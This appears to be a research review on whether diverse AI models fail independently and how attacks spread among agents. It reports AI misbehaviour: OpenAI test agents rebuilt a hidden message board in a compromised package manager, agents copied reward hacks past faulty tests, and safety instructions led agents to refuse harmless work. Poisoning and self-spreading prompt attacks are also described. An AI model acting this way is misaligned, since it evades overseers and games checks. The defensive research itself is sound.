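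Mixing models helped most. Three versions from the same model captured 0.27 of the possible gain, and three from at least two models captured 0.44. Mixing languages raised the share from 0.37 to 0.44. Varying the prompt style made hardly any difference (0.41 against 0.44), even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. Some combinations did much better than average. Versions from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two models whose failures overlapped least, captured 0.59 of the gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. Yet no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini together reached a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone. Many of the twelve models were small or old, so the exact figures may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

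Almeida and colleagues, who include one member of Nogueira's group, found larger benefits from diversity under different conditions. They collected thousands of programs for three contest problems, some written by 14 language models and others by people who had submitted them to an online archive before such models were common. They studied pairs rather than majorities, and counted a pair as failing only when both programs failed, as under a veto rule. On one problem, among programs that failed on average five times in 100,000, pairing any two AI-written programs cut failures by a factor of 4,790, and pairing one in C++ with one in Java cut them by a factor of 44,378.

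Pairs of one human-written and one AI-written program did better still in most comparisons. On one problem, at an average failure rate of one in 100,000, such pairs reduced failures 407-fold, compared with 212-fold for two human programs and 119-fold for two AI programs. On another problem, some human–AI pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini had conceded that this effect, called negative covariance, might be only a mathematical curiosity.

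These enormous factors need careful interpretation. To reach such low failure rates, Almeida and colleagues discarded the worse programs step by step, until the pools consisted largely of perfect ones. They warn that a single remaining type of fault can then inflate the result. One pairing of human programs with small local models produced a factor of 2.9 million, mostly because the AI programs failed often and at random while the human programs provided nearly all the reliability. The programming problems are also far simpler than most real software. Still, the two studies agree that AI-written programs fail together too often, and that versions from different sources fail together less.

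### High dependability

*N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Thomas, 2026), posted on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected to reading too much into such gains. Thomas was commenting on an earlier project, in which language models had written five implementations of one long specification, but the objection applies equally to the voting results of Ron and colleagues. In Thomas's account of the 1986 experiment, people with similar educations make similar oversights. Several language models may also have a similar weakness, and Thomas wanted more research before anyone claimed that the technique was good enough for high-dependability safety applications.

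The limits of testing support this caution. If a triple passes a million random tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about three in a million. Safety engineers often need a rate closer to one in a billion. Multiplying the failure rates of separate versions could give a figure that low, but only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because the shared failures that would disprove it are too rare to observe.

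### Random tests and chosen inputs

All these results count failures on test inputs that nobody chose in order to break a particular system. In the data from Ron and colleagues, voting among three versions removed about two thirds of the failures on random inputs. It helps less against an attacker who knows every fault that the million tests revealed and can submit any input. That attacker can make 21 of the 48 single versions (44%) and 5,452 of the 17,296 triples (32%) fail, so voting reduces the share of vulnerable systems by little more than a quarter. An attacker can find the circle mistake without inside knowledge by asking the same coding agents for a few versions of the program and looking for what they get wrong.

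Versions also tend to resemble each other most on rare inputs. Nogueira and colleagues tested ordinary inputs and edge cases, such as the largest permitted values, separately. On ordinary inputs, 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than independence predicts, compared with 72% on edge cases. They also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on the overall size of a grid and ignoring how its values were arranged. Such programs look fairly diverse when their failures are compared input by input, but an attacker who understands the cause may be able to construct an input that defeats most of them.

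Fault counts also don't show what kind of damage a fault allows. A wrong answer about a circle and a flaw that lets an outsider take over the computer each count as one failure, and tests built from valid inputs may never trigger the flaw. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable. The models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes such overlap to training data, since different companies' models learn from much the same public code. Someone who plants insecure examples in that code may therefore influence several models at once.

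### Variants built to differ

Knight and Leveson ended their 1986 paper with a comparison to hardware. Hardware designers work out how components could fail together and change the design to prevent it, rather than trusting separate teams to avoid each other's mistakes by luck. Twenty years later, Knight co-wrote a paper with Cox, Evans and colleagues that applied this approach to software security. *N-Variant Systems* (2006) describes a system that does this and presents it as an alternative to defences that depend on secrets.

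An N-variant system runs two or more automatically generated variants of one program on the same input, while a monitor compares their behaviour. The builder constructs the variants so that, for a given class of attack, no single input can compromise them all. If an input in that class takes over one variant, at least one other behaves differently, and the monitor raises an alarm.

Many attacks, for example, depend on supplying the exact memory address of something the attacker wants to use. The builder can place one variant entirely in the lower half of the available addresses and the other entirely in the upper half. Both variants receive the same input, so any address the attacker supplies is invalid in at least one of them. Cox and colleagues applied the idea to these attacks and to attacks that insert and run foreign code, and built a working prototype.

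Ordinary N-version programming can at best make joint failures rare on average. In an N-variant system, the probability of an undetected joint compromise is zero for every input in the class, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the input carefully. Knowing the design does not help either. If a defender only shuffles the memory layout of one program, an attacker who discovers the layout can get through, but an attacker who knows both layouts of an N-variant system still needs one address that is valid in both.

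The guarantee covers only attacks that the builder designed the variants to handle differently. If the program has a logical flaw that lets any customer cancel another customer's order, both variants will cancel the order, and the monitor will detect no difference. Each additional class of attack requires another difference between the variants. For example, *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, by Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues, extended the method to attacks that corrupt stored data. An attacker who can compromise just one variant may also be able to stop the service repeatedly by triggering the alarm.

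Language models can produce designed differences too. *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool in which a language model rewrites a function in different ways and a formal checker discards every rewrite that it cannot prove equivalent to the original. The tool produced 234 equivalent variants of 30 functions from real cryptography and multimedia software, and 126 of these were still distinct after compilation into machine instructions. The variants are meant to protect against bugs in the compiler. Such bugs often depend on the exact wording of the source code, so a bug that corrupts one variant will probably not affect another, and the program stops if the variants disagree. But any mistake in the original is also in every variant, because each provably does what the original does.

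Applying the N-variant method to the database company's reviewers would be much harder. Two variants of a conventional program give the same output on honest input, so a difference between them is good evidence of an attack. But two language models often disagree about honest requests, and a monitor that treated every disagreement as an attack would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. The larger obstacle is that a builder can divide memory addresses exactly in half but has no obvious way to divide misleading memos so that each can deceive only one of two models. A company that chooses reviewers from different developers therefore relies on differences that nobody designed for this purpose.

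## Whether different AI models make different mistakes

Researchers can measure these accidental differences by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Two reviewers from different companies have nominal diversity, meaning only that their labels differ. The database company needs behavioural diversity, meaning that when one reviewer gets a request wrong, the other should get it right. Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, because they have answer keys and public leaderboards hold the responses of hundreds of models.

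### Measuring shared mistakes

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong. It can mislead when models are accurate, because they agree on most questions by both being right. For example, two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 questions and never fail on the same one agree on 80% of the questions. Two other models that are each 60% accurate on the same questions and share 280 of their 400 failures agree on 76%. Raw agreement therefore rates the first pair as more alike, even though only the second pair has failures in common.

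| | Two 90% models | Two 60% models |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 480 |
| Only one right | 200 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 280 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 76% |
| Agreement if failures were independent | 82% | 52% |
| Agreement corrected for accuracy | −0.11 | 0.50 |

The 90% models would make an ideal pair of reviewers, while the 60% models would often fail together, even though the 90% models agree with each other more often.

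The last row of the table uses error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues devised for image classifiers in 2020. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, explain it and build on it. If the two models have accuracies a₁ and a₂, independent failures would give an agreement of c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). With c_obs as the observed agreement, error consistency is

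κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The measure is 0 if the models fail independently, 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions, and negative if they fail together less often than they would by chance. Kohli calculated effective votes from the correlation of failures, which equals this measure when both models are equally accurate.

Neither measure distinguishes two models that choose the same wrong answer from two that choose different wrong answers, but Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, does. It calculates the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. It then corrects for accuracy in much the same way as error consistency does.

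A simpler method is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. The result does not carry over directly to reviewers that can only approve or refuse. The only way to be wrong about a bad request is to approve it, so two reviewers that both fail on it always agree. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong on the same request.

### How much models from different developers share

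*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used this simpler method on two leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. The leaderboard from Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average pair there agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

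On Helm, two models from the same developer agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different developers, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.6 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture by 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy by 5.0. Once the regression accounted for accuracy, the models' size had little effect on agreement, but each standard deviation of difference in size lowered it by about two points, so pairing a large model with a small one slightly increases behavioural diversity.

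Models from different companies can still give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the software company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel and colleagues found the same link between capability and similarity. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind people use as agents. One possible explanation is that accurate models miss only the hardest questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong option or even a mistake in the answer key. In a preliminary check, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder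 questions, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

In the same study, nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked a small Qwen model correct more often than Llama-3.1-70B (71% versus 67% of the time), although the small Qwen model scored lower on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after a correction for accuracy. A reviewer model from another company may therefore approve the orchestrator's mistakes because it would have made them too.

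Kohli tested nine AI judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and failures were almost as correlated between judges from different developers as between judges from the same one. The average correlation was 0.39 for pairs from different developers and about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent failures would have produced fewer than one such question.

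How hard people find the questions explains little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which human annotators had disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell to 0.06. The models evidently share difficulties that people don't have, so a company cannot find its AI reviewers' common weak spots just by asking staff which requests look tricky. An error in this test means disagreeing with most of the annotators, and some of the questions have no clear answer. But even where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

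### Predicting which models will fail together

If labels are a poor guide, a builder needs another way to find models that fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for one in the models' ordinary writing. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They then compressed pairs of responses, separately and together, and calculated

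distance = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the length of a text after compression. If two texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing the longer one alone, and the distance is small. Some of the distance merely reflects which characters the texts contain. Tieman and Markou estimated that part by shuffling the contents of each response and repeating the calculation, and they removed it. What remains depends on the order in which the models arrange their text.

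They next tested the same models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer when at least one of the two was wrong. To correct for chance, they used the other 36 models to estimate how likely a model was to choose each wrong answer. Pairs with less similar writing patterns shared fewer mistakes. The rank correlation was −0.22 after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Difference in meaning barely predicted shared mistakes (−0.02 after controlling for capability), so a builder can't assume that two models will make different mistakes just because they give different answers to open-ended questions.

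The effect is modest, since a correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls. It also depends on the shuffling step. Without that step, greater distance went with more shared failure. Tieman and Markou call developer labels weak proxies for independence, but they did not include shared developer as a rival predictor, so they have not shown that their measure does better. They also did not test whether a team of models that are far apart performs better. The method may help a builder narrow down a long list of models, but the builder would still have to test the finalists on the bad requests the company fears.

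### Prompts, training, tools and base models

A builder can also make agents differ while using one developer's models, for instance by giving them different role prompts or tools. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that adding diverse agents helps more than adding copies of the same one. On seven benchmarks, teams of identical agents improved with the first few additions and then levelled off, and two diverse agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones. A mixture of three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) also did better than the average of runs that used only one of them.

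In their explanation, another answer helps only if it contains information that the earlier answers lack. Let K be the number of effectively different lines of reasoning in the team, and α the chance that a new one uncovers evidence the team is still missing. Under their assumptions, on average at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. If α is 0.5, two different lines of reasoning leave at most 25%, while sixteen copies that reason alike may leave 50%. This explains the levelling off well enough, but the evidence for mixing models is weaker than it looks. A mixed team that beats the average single model may still do worse than the best of the three, and the benchmarks measured accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

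Varying the agents' personas had a smaller effect. When Yang and colleagues gave agents from the same pool of models different personas instead of a shared one, voting accuracy rose by 0.8 to 4.0 points on school mathematics problems and by 2.4 to 6.3 points on school science questions. Two agents with different personas still did worse than sixteen with the same one (87.3% vs. 89.7% in mathematics and 81.8% vs. 84.9% in science). Nogueira and colleagues found hardly any gain from varying the prompt style in programming, so the benefit probably depends on the task.

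Random sampling does not seem to remove the correlation between different models' errors. When Kohli raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, the nine-judge panel's effective votes went from 2.18 to 2.17. Rewording the prompt had the same tiny effect, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the figure to 1.94. But Kohli made each change for all the judges at once, so these results don't show how much several copies would differ if each had its own settings.

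Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, often leaves the base model's mistakes in place. The Hugging Face leaderboard includes many models that individuals fine-tuned from a large developer's base model. This probably explains part of the 7.6 points that a shared architecture added. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which adds vision to a closely related text model, chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

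Giving reviewers different tools may be the database company's most promising way to make them differ, although these studies of shared errors tested models without tools. If one of two reviewers can check a forged memo against the security team's own records, the attacker has to corrupt those records too. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a similar case, in which a judge and text-matching rules failed almost independently.

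### When a weaker model adds nothing

This leaves out the possibility that one model is better than the other. Suppose a weaker reviewer misses every bad request that a stronger one misses, and some others. If each has a veto, the pair lets through the same bad requests as the stronger reviewer would alone. The weaker reviewer then adds only wrongful refusals, and the company would do better to replace it with the stronger model.

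Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, provide data to test this objection when models are under attack. They had 13 models answer questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology by searching the web, and planted false pages among the search results. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the attacker's product. Each model faced the same 264 attacks, so the failures of related models can be compared case by case. The last column here shows how many shared failures to expect if the models failed independently.

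| Stronger and weaker model | Failures of the stronger | Failures of the weaker | Shared failures | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano | 2 | 17 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 53 | 19 | 4.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemini-3.5-Flash | 56 | 68 | 33 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash | 56 | 83 | 38 | 17.6 |
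| Gemini-3.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | 68 | 83 | 49 | 21.4 |

The two GPT models fit the objection exactly, because nano failed on both of the cases that mini failed on. The correlation coefficient does not show this. It is only 0.33, below the average for Kohli's panel, because nano also failed on fifteen cases that mini got right. The Claude models fit the objection trivially, because Sonnet never failed. The Gemini and DeepSeek models do not fit it. If Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemini-3.5-Flash had each had a veto, 33 attacks would have got through, compared with 56 for the better model alone.

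So even within a family, one model's failures are not always a subset of another's. The practical advice behind the objection is still sound here, because a company that replaced both Gemini models with GPT-5.4-mini would have let through only two attacks.

On ordinary test questions, the best model in a group rarely seems to get right everything that the other members do. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed all 31,900 groups of two, three or four from 30 models and compared their answers on 356 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. In every group, some member correctly answered a question that the group's best model got wrong. Only about 10% of groups of three scored higher by majority vote than their best member did alone, but a veto needs only one member to be right.

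Kim also shows how a builder could pick weak models by mistake while looking for diverse ones. One measure of diversity counts the questions on which at least one of two models is wrong. Across groups of three, it had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the models' average error rate, so it was mostly measuring inaccuracy. A simple identity connects the other usual measures:

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong

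For the 60% models in the earlier example, this is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. If two pairs have the same average accuracy, the pair that disagrees more must share fewer failures. If their accuracy differs, the pair that disagrees more may just contain a worse model. After Kim controlled for the accuracy of the best member and of the group, only shared failure had a consistent relationship with the gain from voting (−0.43 for groups of three). That relationship was much weaker on hard questions (about −0.2), and attackers look for hard cases.

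### Mistakes on tests and failures under attack

A model usually fails a test question because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, but it fails under attack because it trusts something it shouldn't, and it can have one weakness without the other. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the small GPT-5.4-nano recommended the attacker's product in 6.4% of cases, while Gemini-3.1-Pro did so in 21.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the GPT models, which made fewer than 1.4 searches per case, did well because they relied on what they already knew. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched more but often noticed that the planted pages looked coordinated. Measuring how often the models share errors on MMLU-Pro would not have revealed either habit.

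Most of the models were far more vulnerable to false evidence than to hidden commands. On average, instructions hidden in a page worked in only 0.3% of cases, while a chain of false sources that cited one another worked in 37%. An attacker could therefore choose a promising method without knowing which of the models a company used. However, the models differed in which kind of false evidence deceived them more often. Several false pages that seemed to agree independently deceived Gemini-3-Flash in 73% of cases, compared with 66% for the citation chain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 34% and 61%.

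A smaller experiment by Chen and colleagues better supports the idea that different attacks defeat different agents. They planted pages promoting a fabricated add-on skill for AI agents, then asked models to recommend skills. GPT-5.4-mini, which had failed on only 2 of the 264 earlier attacks, recommended the fabricated skill in 17 of 18 cases. The newer GPT-5.5 did so in 16, so an upgrade would barely have helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and as a second reviewer with a veto it would have stopped all of these attacks. But in ten similar tests without any attack, Claude never gave a useful answer, while GPT-5.4-mini always did, so a company that gave Claude a veto over this task would also have been unable to install real skills.

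## Monoculture: one attack spreading among identical agents

When thousands of agents run on the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can use it against all the others. Compromised agents may also pass the attack on in their own messages. Such a population is called a monoculture, a term from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single variety of a crop.

### The debate about identical software

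In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley noted that genetic variety usually lets part of a population survive a disease, but computers that run identical programs lack this protection. They proposed keeping the standard programs and varying details that users never notice. They changed a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, to add random amounts of unused space to a program's memory. An attack that relies on exact positions in memory may then work on one copy and fail on another.

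Geer, Bace and colleagues took the argument to the software market in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Most desktop computers ran Microsoft's Windows, so a single worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could disrupt a large part of the world's computing at once. They wanted governments to stop depending so heavily on one supplier. (A trade group that included rivals of Microsoft published the report, though the technical argument stands or falls without them.)

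Birman and Schneider replied in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that this was too simple, because attackers change methods when one stops working. Some attacks exploit mistakes by the people who set up and run the software. Standard software helps against these, since experts can work out one good configuration and apply it everywhere. Other attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and for these Birman and Schneider recommended the kind of automatic variation that Forrest and her colleagues had proposed. A third group exploits a system's assumptions about whom to trust, and neither uniformity nor diversity helps much against these attacks. They concluded that a monoculture with automatic variation was a sensible defence.

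Builders of AI agents can easily copy the first half of this defence by standardising on one model, but they have no proven way to vary its copies so that an attack on one fails on the next. Random sampling and reworded prompts are the obvious candidates, but in Kohli's experiments they barely changed how often a panel of judges failed together. The forged memo in the database company's files is also close to an attack on trust, the kind of attack against which Birman and Schneider expected both policies to help least.

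Identical agents are also easier to maintain. A company with one model can put all its testing into that model, and one correction reaches every agent. With four models it needs four sets of tests, and it may neglect the model it uses least. But a faulty update to a single shared model reaches every agent just as quickly as a correction does. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved.

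The case for mixing products depends on their having different flaws. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Garcia, Bessani and colleagues checked this for eleven operating systems, using about fifteen years of reports in the US National Vulnerability Database. After excluding flaws in applications and flaws that can be exploited only with local access, they found that more than half of the 55 possible pairs shared at most one vulnerability. Systems with a common ancestry, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more. This field evidence is encouraging, and clearer than any comparable evidence for language models, whose mistakes overlap even across developers. But it covers only reported flaws, and counting flaws does not show how hard they are to exploit.

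### Partial loss and total loss

Suppose the database company runs four hundred agents, and each backbone model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can use this year. The company can run all four hundred agents on one model, or a hundred on each of four models whose flaws are independent. With four models, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the chance that all four do is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

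| | One make | Four independent makes |
|---|---|---|
| Some agents fall | 10% | 34% |
| At least half fall | 10% | 5.2% |
| All fall | 10% | 0.01% |
| Average share that falls | 10% | 10% |

If damage is proportional to the number of agents lost, diversity replaces rare complete losses with more frequent partial ones, without reducing the average damage.

Which figure matters more depends on what one compromised agent can do. If every agent can read the whole customer database, an attacker needs only one of them to steal it, so the 34% matters more. Using a mix of makes more than triples that risk. If the agents answer customers' questions and can stand in for one another, the company can survive the loss of a hundred, so the risk of losing them all matters more. Both risks can matter in the same system. An attacker has to defeat all four vetoing reviewers to get a harmful change approved,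 but only one to block honest changes.

Suppose the company concentrates its testing budget on one make instead of spreading it over four, and this cuts the chance of a usable flaw in that make from 10% to 2.5%. Standardising then gives a lower chance of any loss (2.5% against 34%) and a lower average share lost (2.5% against 10%), but losing everything is still 250 times more likely than with four makes. Under these assumptions, the company should probably standardise if it could recover from losing everything for a day, but should diversify if it could not.

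The 0.01% figure also assumes that the four makes share no flaws. If they all rely on one software library, and that library has a 1% chance of a usable flaw, the chance of total loss is at least 1%, a hundred times higher. Adding a fifth make that uses the same library would hardly lower it.

### Shared models and shared surroundings

Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, applied the idea to AI agents in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses the term "monoculture collapse" for agents built on similar models that prove vulnerable to the same inputs or scenarios. It considers the agents of a single organisation, which controls how it configures and deploys them. That control makes it easy for the organisation to standardise its agents, but also lets it choose to vary them.

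A later explainer, Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, adds a reason operators may miss the problem. Everyone notices when a worm crashes half the computers in an office, but if one forged memo deceives five reviewers on the same model, the log contains five confident approvals, just as it would for an honest request. The explainer therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement on new or ambiguous cases as a warning sign. This seems reasonable for a sample of cases that people then inspect, though good reviewers will also agree on easy requests. When it published its 2025 report, Gradient Institute regarded the danger to AI agents as largely theoretical, extrapolated from older work on algorithms.

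Agents can also share an environment. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all had access to one internal package manager, a service that supplies software components. They compromised it and used file names inside it as a hidden message board. OpenAI once cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents set it up again. OpenAI's researchers, who presented the details at the Black Hat security conference, had switched off monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals, so ordinary deployments may differ a good deal.

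Anderson expects similar trouble wherever many agents read the same code repository or popular website, because one harmful feature there could redirect all of them in the same week. Using different models protects against this only if they respond differently to that feature. He recommends that a monitor come from a different model family than the agents it watches.

### How far an attack spreads

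The discussion so far has assumed that agents don't infect each other. If they do, the infection tends to grow when each infected agent infects more than one new agent on average, and it dies out when the average is below one.

Suppose an infected agent contacts six others and the attack succeeds half the time. In a network of identical agents, each infection causes 6 × 0.5 = 3 more, so one infected agent leads on average to 3 new infections, then 9, then 27. If the network has four equally common makes of agent and the attack works only on one, three quarters of the contacts reach agents it can't infect. Each infection then causes 6 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75 more, and an outbreak infects an average of 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 agents, including the first.

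An attack that transfers is harder to stop. Let t be its success rate on other makes as a share of its success rate on the first. With k contacts, success rate p and m equally common makes, the number of new infections is

R = k × p × [1/m + (1 − 1/m) × t]

With t = 50%, four makes give R = 3 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or about 1.9, so the attack spreads. If contacts are random, a large outbreak eventually reaches about 71% of the agents, compared with 94% in the uniform network. With four makes, R falls below one only if t is under 11%. Adding makes helps only up to a point, because R stays above one whenever t is more than a third, even if every agent is a different make.

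Mixing the makes within each department also slows an attack from the first step. If the sales department runs on one make and accounting on another, and agents mostly message their own department, the attack meets few agents of a different make until it has spread through the department where it started. But an attacker might put attacks for all four makes into one message, which brings R back to 3 if the attacks don't interfere with each other. The Morris worm of 1988 carried code for two kinds of computer.

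Instead of mixing different makes of agent, a builder can lower p, the chance that the attack succeeds on each contact. With six contacts per agent, R falls below one in a uniform network once p is below one in six. Cutting p from 50% to 16% therefore stops the spread without any diversity, so the value of mixing different makes depends on how hard it is to make each agent more resistant.

### Self-spreading prompts

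In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. They used a language model to rewrite the messages over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared software project, and one carried the idea from the start. At the end, a judge read the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

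An ideology of AI supremacy spread in teams running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more widely. The tests compared models rather than mixed teams, so they give only a rough idea of what mixing might do. If half of a network's agents were immune and the others caught the infection from half their contacts, R would fall from 3 to 1.5, and the infection would still spread. A builder who knew which models were immune would get a more secure system by using only those, though it would be less diverse.

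Distance also weakened the infection. Far fewer agents adopted the idea when the first agent could reach only one teammate, who had to pass it to the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues then studied longer chains, in which pairs of agents met briefly and then kept only their saved files. They estimated the infection rate p at each step and noted that an idea tends to grow exponentially if agents meet more than 1/p others, the same threshold as in the model above. Some ideas survived ten steps, while others kept spreading but lost their content because each agent rephrased the message and blended it with its own instructions. A message about one country's dominance gradually became a note about computer infrastructure. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a more varied population to distort such messages further, but they did not test one.

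Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune to them. In the mathematical model, that gives more protection than using any realistic number of different makes of agent. However, the warning was tested against ideas that had evolved without it, so it is uncertain how well it would work against an attacker who expects it.

### The security tax

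Warnings can also make agents less useful. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. After the agents started a normal task, one received instructions to damage the equipment. In some runs the agents passed the instructions along, usually in their own words, until one carried them out.

The researchers tried to defend the agents either with general safety instructions or with what they called a vaccine, a false memory of having safely handled an unrelated malicious request. Each defence had a passive version, which taught the agent to refuse, and an active version, which also taught it to work against the attack's spread. The researchers then measured how often agents accepted odd but harmless requests.

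| Defence | Runs without damage | Harmless odd requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made the agents suspicious of nearly everything unusual. With active instructions, one version of GPT-4o stopped every attack but accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. The active vaccine protected slightly better without reducing acceptance of harmless requests, so the "tax" in the title applies to one kind of defence rather than to security in general.

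The five models, all older ones from OpenAI, differed in ways the averages don't show. Safety instructions seemed to make GPT-3.5 less secure (72% or 67% of runs without damage, compared with 86%), and the passive vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini. With 36 runs for each combination, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Peigné and colleagues also note that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. Even so, a builder who replaces diversity with stricter instructions has to account for the honest work that agents then refuse, as with a second veto.

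### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents may also pick up bad behaviour from each other even when nobody has attacked them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test, so an honest agent had to fail or report the fault.

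In Vaid's experiments, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then let teammates read a shared record of earlier submissions, which marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The label mattered, but cheating also spread without it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the next agents could still read the rejected code, and 59 of the 172 cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that any visible cheat supplies a working method. Each explanation fits part of the evidence.

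This is a problem for the database company because its reviewer might reject a dangerous change but leave the draft in a log that every agent reads. The next orchestrator could then find a method there that it would not have thought of itself.

Models differed widely in how readily they copied cheats. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, as did 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A mixed network might therefore slow the spread of cheating, but Vaid ran the large networks only on Luna. Choosing resistant agents by brand would also be risky. In another 2026 study, which Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

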